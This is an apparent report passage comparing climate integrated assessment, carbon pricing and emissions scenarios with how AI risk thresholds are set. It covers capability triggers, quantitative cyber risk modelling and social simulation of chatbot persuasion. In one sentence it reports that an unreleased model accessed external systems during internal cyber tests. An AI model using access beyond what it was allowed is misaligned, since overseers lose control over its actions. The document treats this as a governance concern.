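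Whether the price measures a benefit depends on the law. If Parliament has fixed total emissions, the cost of an extra tonne is the cost of the cut that offsets it, as in DICE when a temperature limit binds. If the government will miss its target anyway, the extra tonne goes into the air, and its cost is the damage it causes. The United States has no binding national limit, and Aldy and colleagues doubt that a price based only on costs would satisfy its rules requiring agencies to count benefits.

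The two sides even disagree about which price encourages countries to leave emissions cuts to others. The Department of Energy and Climate Change feared that each country would choose a damage estimate that suited it. The American estimate that counted only domestic damage was a seventh of the worldwide one, which shows that this can happen. Aldy and colleagues reply that a price based on worldwide damage makes each country count the harm it does to others, while a national target is focused on the country itself. Neither price can make a reluctant government cooperate, though both can support cooperation.

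Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, argue that standard IAMs cannot handle extreme risks. They also object that the Biden administration's interim value, $62 a tonne for 2030, was too low to reach net zero by 2050. This second objection is weak on its own, because officials presented the $62 as an estimate of damage, not as the price needed to reach a target. Stern and colleagues reply that governments have already balanced the risks of warming against the cost of containing it. Given the history of the 2 °C limit, that overstates how far governments weighed the two.

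Any arbitrary choice in a target also affects the target-consistent price. Britain's first target, the 80% cut, was recommended by the Committee on Climate Change, an official advisory body. The committee wanted the central estimate of warming in 2100 to be as close as possible to 2 °C, and the chance of 4 °C to be below 1%. It looked for world emissions paths that met both conditions, then worked out Britain's share. Whether a path meets the 1% risk threshold depends on the tail of a probability distribution, which is the part climate scientists know least about. The uncertainty that led officials to stop relying on damage estimates therefore still affected the price, through the target. But the committee used its threshold once, to advise a legislature that could take other things into account, and the threshold did not trigger anything automatically.

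### From storylines to pathways

The second change was in projections of the future. In 2000 the IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, for which six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios from four storylines. For example, one storyline described a rich and closely connected world, and another described a divided world with a fast-growing population. None of the scenarios included new climate policies. The teams projected emissions for each storyline, and climate modellers then used those emissions to project warming.

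This sequence was slow because climate modellers had to wait for the economists to finish. The next family of scenarios reversed the order. Modellers published four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) in 2011, each starting from the extra heat the planet traps in 2100. This is 2.6 watts per square metre in RCP2.6 and 8.5 in RCP8.5, which is slightly more than two doublings of carbon dioxide would cause. Climate modellers could begin work at once, while other researchers wrote the social stories separately.

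Those stories became the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* lists them as sustainability, middle of the road, regional rivalry, inequality and fossil-fuelled development. Each has its own path for population and income. Modellers can pair a story with a level of heating by raising the carbon price in an IAM until a simple climate model gives that level. SSP1-2.6 is the sustainable world with 2.6 watts per square metre of heating, and SSP5-8.5 is the fossil-fuelled world with 8.5.

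The newest set of scenarios is for the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which climate research centres around the world run the same experiments. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios that differ mainly in the strength and timing of climate policy.

| Family | What the modellers fix | What they leave open |
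|---|---|---|
| 2000 scenarios | Population, growth and technology, with no new climate policy | How the climate responds, and any change in policy |
| RCPs | Greenhouse gas concentrations and the extra heat in 2100 | The society, technology and policy behind them |
| SSPs | Population, income and broad social trends | Climate policy, and with it most of the emissions |
| CMIP7 | Emissions and land use | Concentrations (in most runs), warming, and the social story that users pair with them |

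Most of the CMIP7 scenarios start from emissions instead of concentrations, so the results will include uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. Earlier rounds left that out, which made the range of warming for each scenario look narrower than it was.

### Schneider's objection

The 2000 report called all its scenarios equally sound and gave no probabilities. The IPCC's next assessment combined the scenarios with a range of climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. In May 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge how serious the projected warming was without knowing how likely the different parts of the range were. He argued that if the experts would not give probabilities, users would supply their own.

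Suppose a law requires emergency measures once the chance of more than 5 °C of warming passes 10%. A reader who treats every value in the report's range of 1.4 to 5.8 °C as equally likely gets a chance of 18% and would apply the law. Another reader of the same report, who thinks the middle of the range most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at each end, gets 7% and would not.

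Less than three months after Schneider's article, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C for the warming. To calculate it, they treated the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely, although the IPCC had said only that the scenarios were equally sound.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who helped write the scenario report, replied to Schneider that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated measurements. Future emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and there is only one future to observe. Publishing a probability might also change those choices.

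This is a reasonable argument for a government deciding how much to emit, since a forecast of its own decision is of little use to it. The argument is much weaker for an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall. She cannot influence the world's emissions, so she has to treat them as uncertain, and any height she picks implies a judgment about how likely different levels of emissions are.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities for their scenarios. They note that researchers have produced probabilistic emissions projections, including Rennert and colleagues, who built the GIVE model. But such projections require methodological choices and subjective judgements that the research community does not agree on. They leave the likelihood of their scenarios to later research.

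### How the worst case became business as usual

RCP8.5 is the best test of Schneider's objection. It comes from the upper end of the published scenarios without climate policy. In it, population grows fast, technology improves slowly and the world burns far more coal. By 2100 the planet is about 4.3 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

Many researchers came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the path the world would follow without further action. This was understandable, because it was the only one of the four RCPs that its modelling team had built without climate policy, which made it the obvious choice for a study comparing action with inaction. A 2011 paper by its developers also described it at one point as a business-as-usual case. It suited climate scientists too, because strong warming stands out clearly from natural variation. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel used RCP8.5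 for their earlier estimate that world income in 2100 would be 23% lower, and their abstract attributes the loss to "unmitigated warming".

The mistake can greatly inflate the estimated benefits of climate policy. The middle CMIP7 scenario, which assumes current policies, reaches about 2.9 °C of warming, according to *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a summary on an online forum. With the damage function in DICE-2023, holding warming to 2 °C instead of 2.9 °C saves 1.5% of world output. Holding it to 2 °C instead of 4.3 °C saves 5.0%. Using the higher baseline more than triples the estimated benefit, which is about the same effect as tripling the damage function.

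In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, more coal than some estimates said people could recover. Existing policies were expected to lead to about 3 °C of warming. Studies could still use RCP8.5, but Hausfather and Peters wanted them to present it as an unlikely worst case. They also described in words roughly how likely the main scenarios were, which the scenarios' makers had refused to do.

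Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied later that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for emissions up to 2050 under existing policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match relied on uncertain figures for land-use emissions and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below those in RCP8.5. Their argument was stronger, because the RCPs had barely diverged by 2020, so fifteen years of past emissions could not show which of them the world would follow in 2080.

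Two other defences of RCP8.5 are stronger, although they are good reasons to run the scenario and do not make it a forecast. The first is that warming soils and forests might release more carbon than models project, so concentrations could be high even with moderate emissions. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely, but for this reason it did not rule out the concentrations. The second is that scientists can study the effects of 3 °C of warming by looking at an RCP8.5 run when it passes 3 °C in the 2060s, provided the speed of warming does not matter much.

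The label has also done political damage. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "gold standard science" that cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of how they had misused research. Critics of climate policy could quote climate researchers on this point.

### The new high scenario

Van Vuuren and colleagues now call the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions. In their own High scenario, where emissions are "as high as plausible", countries abandon climate policies, put up trade barriers and return to fossil fuels. They burn considerably more fossil fuel than the world's known reserves, but less than geologists think may exist.

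Van Vuuren and colleagues also state that the High scenario is neither business as usual nor the reference case for the others. Roger Pielke, who writes often on the misuse of climate scenarios, likewise contrasts SSP5-8.5, a "retired reference scenario", with High, which is exploratory. The Medium scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025, and Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it is not a "most likely" case either. Many users will probably treat it as one, since it is in the middle and its definition includes current policy.

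The range of expected warming in 2100 has narrowed to between about 1.5 °C and almost 3.5 °C. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 under the new high scenario, because climate sensitivity may be higher than the central estimate.

The scenarios come without probabilities, but their design depends on judgements of probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect scenarios at the edges of the range to be less likely than those inside it. Leaving out SSP5-8.5 was a judgement that its probability is negligible. They describe plausibility as subjective. It is also conditional on an assumption made in every scenario, that climate change does no damage to the economy. This assumption has a sound reason, because other researchers will use the runs to estimate damage and would otherwise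 count it twice. But it is least realistic in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

### Why counting scenarios gives no odds

The share of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't measure how likely that outcome is. The IPCC's 2022 report sorted 1,202 scenarios by how much warming they produce, and 700 of them, or 58%, had at least an even chance of staying below 2 °C. The share was this high because governments and research funders had asked modellers how to meet that limit.

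A share of a sample estimates a probability only if each possible case had a known chance of being selected. Pollsters can sample people this way, but nobody can sample futures this way, and modelling teams submit whatever runs their projects produced. Suppose nine teams submit one scenario each, with little carbon removal, and a tenth submits 40 variants that rely on it heavily. Heavy removal then appears in 82% of the scenarios but in only one of the ten models. Because the 40 variants share that model's assumptions, they are closer to one independent result than to 40. The count also leaves out failed runs, the selection effect that Tavoni and Tol described.

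The same caution applies to Britain's carbon price, which is based on the median of the IPCC scenarios. Half the runs exceed that price, but this doesn't mean it has an even chance of being too low. If one team had added 20 runs with cheap carbon removal, the median could have fallen, and with it the estimated benefit of British insulation schemes, without any new evidence about costs. The UK government acknowledges that no single price path is the true one for a given temperature target. It uses the median as a practical choice, which is defensible as long as officials also test the range.

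Giving each model equal weight, as American officials did with DICE, FUND and PAGE, would reduce the problem of repeated runs, but choosing equal weights would still be a judgement.

### Where the judgements went

Britain's change made carbon pricing more honest in one important respect, because Parliament now makes the largest value judgement, how far to cut emissions, and voters can hold it accountable for the result. Officials no longer settle that question by choosing an exponent or a discount rate. But a member of Parliament who votes for net zero does not see other choices that affect the price, such as the use of 2040 as the starting year, which raised the 2026 price from about £154 to £264. These choices need the same scrutiny that damage functions have had.

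With scenario sets, modellers no longer had to predict politics, and people could examine a future without first agreeing on how likely it was. But this left thousands of users to judge the probabilities themselves, and most never wrote their judgements down. When a study used RCP8.5 as its baseline, it relied on a view of that scenario's likelihood that readers could not inspect. Presenting results as scenarios also doesn't correct factual errors within them, as the NGFS found with its damage function.

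The lack of probabilities makes a rule with a risk threshold hard to apply. A regulator can use the CMIP7 scenarios to see what would follow if countries abandoned their climate policies, but not to tell whether the chance of their doing so is above or below 10%. Someone has to estimate that chance before the rule can work, and it is better if that person is named and publishes their reasoning.

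## How are AI risk triggers set today, and what could social simulation add?

As of late 2026, most AI risk triggers depend on how much computing power went into a model or on what the model can do. A few laws also name a level of harm. Neither the leading companies' frameworks nor the main laws in Europe and California base any duty on a simulation of society, although some researchers want rules tied to estimated risk.

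### What the triggers measure

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to write into a law because a developer can forecast it before training starts. The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic calculations), and gives its developer extra duties. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

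Companies mostly use capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has reached one, they add safeguards before going further. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and found that many depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "material". A few had numbers. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI's first draft proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later dropped it.

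Companies can also rewrite their own triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The company replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July emphasizes published risk reports and outside review of them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI was also preparing another version of its framework.

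California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Act requires developers to define and assess thresholds for such risks and publish their assessments (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). It gives a size of harm but no probability, so it does not contain a complete risk threshold. One company could act when it estimates a 1% yearly chance of such an event, while another could wait until the chance is 10%.

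SB 53's definition also covers only harm from a single incident. It would not cover a chatbot slowly changing the beliefs of 50 million people, however much damage followed.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more analysis. Signatories must use "state of the art" methods to model how systemic risks could lead to harm. The Code doesn't define these methods, and the *Open Problems* paper, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what they are.

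### Three positions on risk thresholds

A capability is only one cause of harm. The same hacking skill does less damage if defenders have good software and attackers have little to gain. A risk threshold would account for this by limiting the harm itself, as other industries do. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

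Koessler and colleagues agree that this is the better principle. It makes a company say in advance how much risk it will accept, which makes it harder to rationalize releasing a valuable model later. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine release decisions, and they warn that a strict limit rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate.

They therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first chooses an acceptable level of risk. Analysts then estimate how capable a model would have to be to pose more risk than that, and this becomes the capability threshold. A bad estimate would still set the threshold too high or too low, but the company could not pass a dangerous model simply by revising the estimate shortly before release.

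Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, take a harder line, arguing that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk and that regulators should not leave industry to set the limits alone. Where estimates are poor, they would set thresholds low enough to leave a margin of safety. Some thresholds would only require closer risk management, not a halt to development. They aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, and many of those they propose are in practice capability thresholds. The one for weapons of mass destruction applies when a model is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, which is as vague as the wording in company frameworks.

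Jackson and colleagues go furthest towards a rule that runs on computed probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. They cite a study in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages written by an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new model can write messages that good. The chance that a target clicks is then:

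0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 12% = 37%

If further tests raise the 60% to 90%, the result rises to 50%. A rule with a 40% limit would then apply, and anyone could see which evidence had changed the outcome.

The January paper says that such results should inform decisions, but that someone must still specify which actions they trigger. *Open Problems*, which shares several authors with it, goes further and describes the goal as probabilities that can trigger deployment pauses or mandatory audits. So far the group has built only small illustrative networks. The group also accepts that society must decide which probability is intolerable, and that this can't be settled with statistics.

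### How to estimate the harm from a cyberattack

The most developed method for producing such numbers comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by choosing scenarios. Each cyber scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They keep a small set of plausible scenarios that fit past attacks and together cover the main ways AI helps attackers.

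They then split each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and then installing malicious software. If every step is necessary, the attack's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked.

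The modellers next estimate what every quantity would be without AI, using past incidents and other statistics. They then choose tests of AI ability relevant to each step, such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. They ask experts what would happen if a given exercise were the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five levels of ability, which gives a curve relating test results to harm.

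In an invented example with three steps, AI raises each step's chance of success from 50%, 40% and 50% to 60%, 50% and 60%, respectively.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 18% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected damage each year | $100 million | $432 million |

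None of the four quantities doubles, but the expected damage more than quadruples because the increases multiply. If a regulator allowed no more than $300 million of added damage a year, this system would exceed the limit by $32 million. If the damage per attack had stayed at $2 million, the added damage would be $246 million and the system would pass.

Experts give a range as well as a best guess. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons with the group and answer again. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution whose average is:

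average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert gives 5 as the most likely number of attempts, with limits of 2 and 20, the average is therefore 7. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the experts' ranges into a distribution of yearly harm. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimate for one step is combined only with that person's estimates for the other steps.

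This is a clear improvement on a label such as "high risk", because critics can say which number they reject. In one check, the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that they asked an expert to review, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person.

The results are much less settled than the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack. The AI systems of the time raised the expected harm in seven of them. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and language models simulating experts gave estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and dollar amounts than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical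 AI became more capable. The language models predicted less total risk than the human experts did, and that gap also widened as the AI became more capable.

Uncertainty is therefore greatest for the most capable systems, the ones for which triggers are most needed. The report recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions. For now, this supports the view of Koessler and colleagues that estimates should inform where a threshold is set but not determine the decision in each case.

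The estimates also tend to be too low because the model leaves out the additional criminals that a higher chance of success would probably attract, and because a handful of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that a low estimate can still help defenders decide which weakness to fix first, but a safety threshold needs something closer to an upper bound.

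Adding detail to a risk model does not always improve it, because each new quantity might be related to all the others. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Modellers usually treat the quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Numerical estimates also may not suit every risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the British government's National Risk Register, which places threats in broad bands of likelihood and impact.

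### Manipulation and lost jobs

The scenario method requires a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, which diffuse harms rarely have. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, but they do not claim that it works for harms that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. *Open Problems* also excludes job loss and algorithmic bias from its scope.

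Raman and colleagues would treat it as intolerable if AI systems could displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate support, leaving large groups with no means to live. They don't say how many jobs count as substantial. A government that waits for the poverty to appear in its statistics will also act too late. To apply the threshold early, someone has to predict how employers and workers will respond to a new system.

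The leading companies treat persuasion differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed it as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The 2025 version removed it. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework* says the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well stop a dishonest campaign, but they are less suited to a shift in opinion that comes from millions of ordinary conversations in which nobody has broken a rule.

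Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the capability was not understood well enough to include in its commitments.

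The EU Code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks and mentions attempts to influence large populations. Tests on individual users therefore can't determine whether the harm is severe, which matters for both the Code and Google's threshold. A company can measure how much a conversation influences one person, but severity depends on how many people have such conversations and what they do afterwards.

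### From one conversation to a population

Experiments can supply the first number. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, had Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. These people had agreed to take part in a study, so the result doesn't show how many voters would choose to have such a conversation, or how their friends would respond.

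A social simulation would add those parts. In the simplest version, everyone moves by the direct effect of the chatbot plus a fraction w of the average movement among the people they know. Let e be the share of people who use the chatbot and d the effect on each user. If everyone has similar friends, the average shift S must satisfy:

S = e × d + w × S, so S = e × d / (1 − w)

Suppose half the population uses the chatbot and it moves each user by 3 points. The direct effect averages 1.5 points across the population. Social influence raises the total to 3 points if w is 0.5 and to 7.5 points if w is 0.8.

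Under the imaginary rule with a 5-point limit, the chatbot would stay just below the limit, at 4.8 points, if w were 0.69, and would exceed it, at 5.2, if w were 0.71. The experiment on individual users is the same in both cases and did not measure w.

That formula can be worked out without a computer, but a simulation becomes useful when people differ, because the average may then not predict the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978 with 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, the first rioter acts alone and nobody follows, even though the crowd's average willingness to riot has barely changed.

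An agent-based model can follow each person in such a crowd and include feedback, in which people influence friends who later influence them. Standard Bayesian networks can't represent this feedback directly, because influence in them runs only one way. The *Open Problems* paper names agent-based modelling as an option for risks that change as people respond to each other, but doesn't develop the idea. Granovetter's example also shows the risk of using such a model for a trigger, since a mistake about one person in a hundred can change the predicted outcome from no riot to a full one.

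### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Language models can populate a simulation without anyone writing rules for each person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. It matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own when asked again two weeks later. This is impressive, but predicting survey answers depends largely on knowing what most people say.

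A harder test gave weaker results. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes, that compared real Americans with their "digital twins". Each twin was a language model given one person's earlier answers to about 500 questions. The average correlation between a person's response and their twin's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from each other, but did little to improve predictions of the population average.

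The twins also varied less than the real people did. This may be the more serious fault for setting a trigger, because a simulated public with too few stubborn or excitable members could miss a cascade like Granovetter's, or produce one that would not happen in reality.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce the spread of answers in a group. Their benchmark, *SimBench*, combines 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model did no better than assuming every answer is equally common. The best model scored about 41. Larger models did better, so today's much stronger systems may well have passed that figure. But the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant made models worse at predicting answers to questions that divide people, and political persuasion is mostly about such questions.

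The evidence on experiments is more encouraging. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and it did as well on unpublished studies that it could not have seen in training. Such predictions could help a regulator who wants to know which of two chatbot designs is more persuasive.

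Setting a trigger also requires knowing the size of the effect, which correlation does not measure. If a model predicts shifts of 2, 4 and 6 points and the true shifts are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true value. GPT-4 tended to overstate the effects. Researchers can correct for this by comparing predictions with known results, as long as the new case resembles the cases used for the correction.

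All four studies look at people answering questions on their own, so none measures w, the influence people have on each other, which decided the outcome in the chatbot example. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews simulations in which language models do interact, and finds that researchers often judged success by whether the behaviour looked believable. A believable conversation is weak evidence that opinion would move by 5 points rather than 2. Modellers could get better evidence by predicting the result of a real change, such as a new social network feature, before it happens.

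### An integrated assessment model of automation

For job loss, the nearest existing tool is an economic model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model because it joins a model of AI development to a model of the economy.

GATE has three linked parts. The first turns investment into "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If computing power grows tenfold and new algorithms need a third as much of it for the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold. The second part turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third is a model of economic growth in which automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The cycle then repeats, but adjustment costs limit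 how fast investment can rise.

The feedback is the main advantage over a simple count of jobs at risk. A forecast that holds investment constant leaves out the possibility that early automation pays for later automation. But the result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate the remaining tasks, and nobody has observed an economy in which AI does most of the work.

GATE also lacks a damage function that turns automation into hardship, which a trigger for job loss would need most. Its three parts produce figures for investment, automation and growth, but output could rise quickly while a large group of workers lost their incomes. To use GATE for Raman and colleagues' threshold, a modeller would have to add who loses work, how soon they find more and how much support they get in the meantime. Epoch offers the model as an interactive tool, so users can change its assumptions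 and see how much the results change.

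## How far does the climate record apply to simulations of social harm?

Like an IAM, a social simulation estimates the effects of an activity and then the harm those effects do. In climate models, the widest disagreements are about the last step, which converts warming into lost output, whereas every step of a social simulation is open to dispute. The climate record therefore probably understates what could go wrong with a rule tied to a social simulation, although social models are easier to test.

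### Two chains compared

The table sets a climate model beside a simulation of a chatbot that pulls public opinion to one side.

| Link | Climate | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Tonnes of carbon dioxide, which national statistics record | Conversations, which the developer can count |
| First effect | Carbon dioxide in the air, which instruments measure | Change in one user's views, which an experiment can measure |
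| Spread | Extra heat and warming, which follow from physics | Users' influence on their friends, for which there is no established figure |
| Total effect | Global average temperature, which thermometers record | Shift in public opinion, which polls record along with every other influence |
| Harm | Lost output and welfare, on which estimates differ widely | Damage to people or to politics, which has no agreed definition |

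The errors in the physical links of the climate chain are fairly small. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.5 °C to 4 °C, a factor of 1.6. By contrast, Bilal and Känzig's estimate of the damage from warming from 1 °C to 2 °C is about twenty times DICE's. In the chatbot example, raising w, the influence people have on each other, from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the shift in opinion by 2.5, and this doesn't include any uncertainty about how harmful the shift is. Both values of w were invented, whereas the range for climate sensitivity comes from decades of measurement.

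People also react to forecasts, whereas carbon dioxide does not. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions can influence what buyers pay, and those prices are then used in later predictions. Similarly, a published warning that a chatbot is close to its legal limit could make users more suspicious of it, or could attract campaigners who want a persuasive tool.

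Matching the real world is only weak evidence that a social model has the causes right. In the early 1970s Thomas Schelling showed that people with only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves can produce a segregated city. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, values the model as an explanation because it showed that strong prejudice was not necessary for segregation. But Larooij and Törnberg note that different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern, and that Schelling's model leaves out causes such as redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in black neighbourhoods. A model built on redlining could produce the same map of the city but a very different forecast of the effect of banning the practice. Similarly, a simulation that reproduces today's political divisions may be wrong about how a chatbot would change them.

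Unlike DICE, language models can give different results when only the layout of their instructions changes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each per round and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. The instructions always described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but the layout varied between plain prose, a bulleted list and a table. Changing only the layout moved the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, while the same change moved it by 1 percentage point in another model.

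DICE gives the same carbon price whether its author lists the parameters in a paragraph or a table. The 76-point effect is the largest in one simple game, so it doesn't show that every simulation is this fragile. But modellers can't tell in advance which harmless-looking choices will change the results, so Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for simulations that inform policy.

Social models have one large advantage over climate models, which is that researchers can test their predictions in controlled experiments. They can randomly choose who talks to a chatbot and have results within weeks, whereas no such experiment is possible on the global climate. Cross and Haber (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, first worked out what their simulated people needed to reproduce the findings of two well-known psychology papers. They then simulated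 new situations. In one, simulated groups contributed more to a shared fund when they could talk before each round, a prediction that researchers can check with human volunteers.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) still called methods for validating simulations of social harm "nascent". These methods could improve much faster than economists can learn about a world 5 °C warmer. But their scale is limited, because an experiment on a few thousand people can't show what happens when half a country uses the same chatbot.

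### No thermometer for influence

Global temperature does well on most of the criteria that Knutti and colleagues set for a target, and governments that disagree about climate policy can still use the same measurements of it, but there is no comparable measure of influence.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports how far six models shifted opinions in dialogue and how often they succeeded. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 produced a larger average shift than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (3.64 against 3.25) but succeeded less often (82.2% against 95.5%). This can happen because Doubao's results varied much more between dialogues. A legal limit would therefore restrict Doubao first if it applied to the average shift, but Qwen first if it applied to the success rate.

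Neither figure measures harm, since a chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit has also shifted an opinion. The report's main concern is persuasion that uses hidden or unfair methods, often against the person's interests, but someone has to judge which methods are unfair and what those interests are.

Polls can track opinion across a whole country, but they also pick up the effects of news, elections and prices. To isolate a chatbot's effect, researchers need a similar group of people who don't use it, and that group shrinks as more people start using the chatbot.

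### Three curves through one point

An invented example shows what this means for a trigger. A regulator has a harm index on which 1 is the harm observed when 2% of people use a system. The law restricts the system once the index reaches 25. If x is the percentage of people exposed, the modeller might choose:

harm = (x / 2)^n

The curve is linear if n is 1, quadratic if n is 2 and cubic if n is 3.

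| People exposed | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10% | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 20% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |

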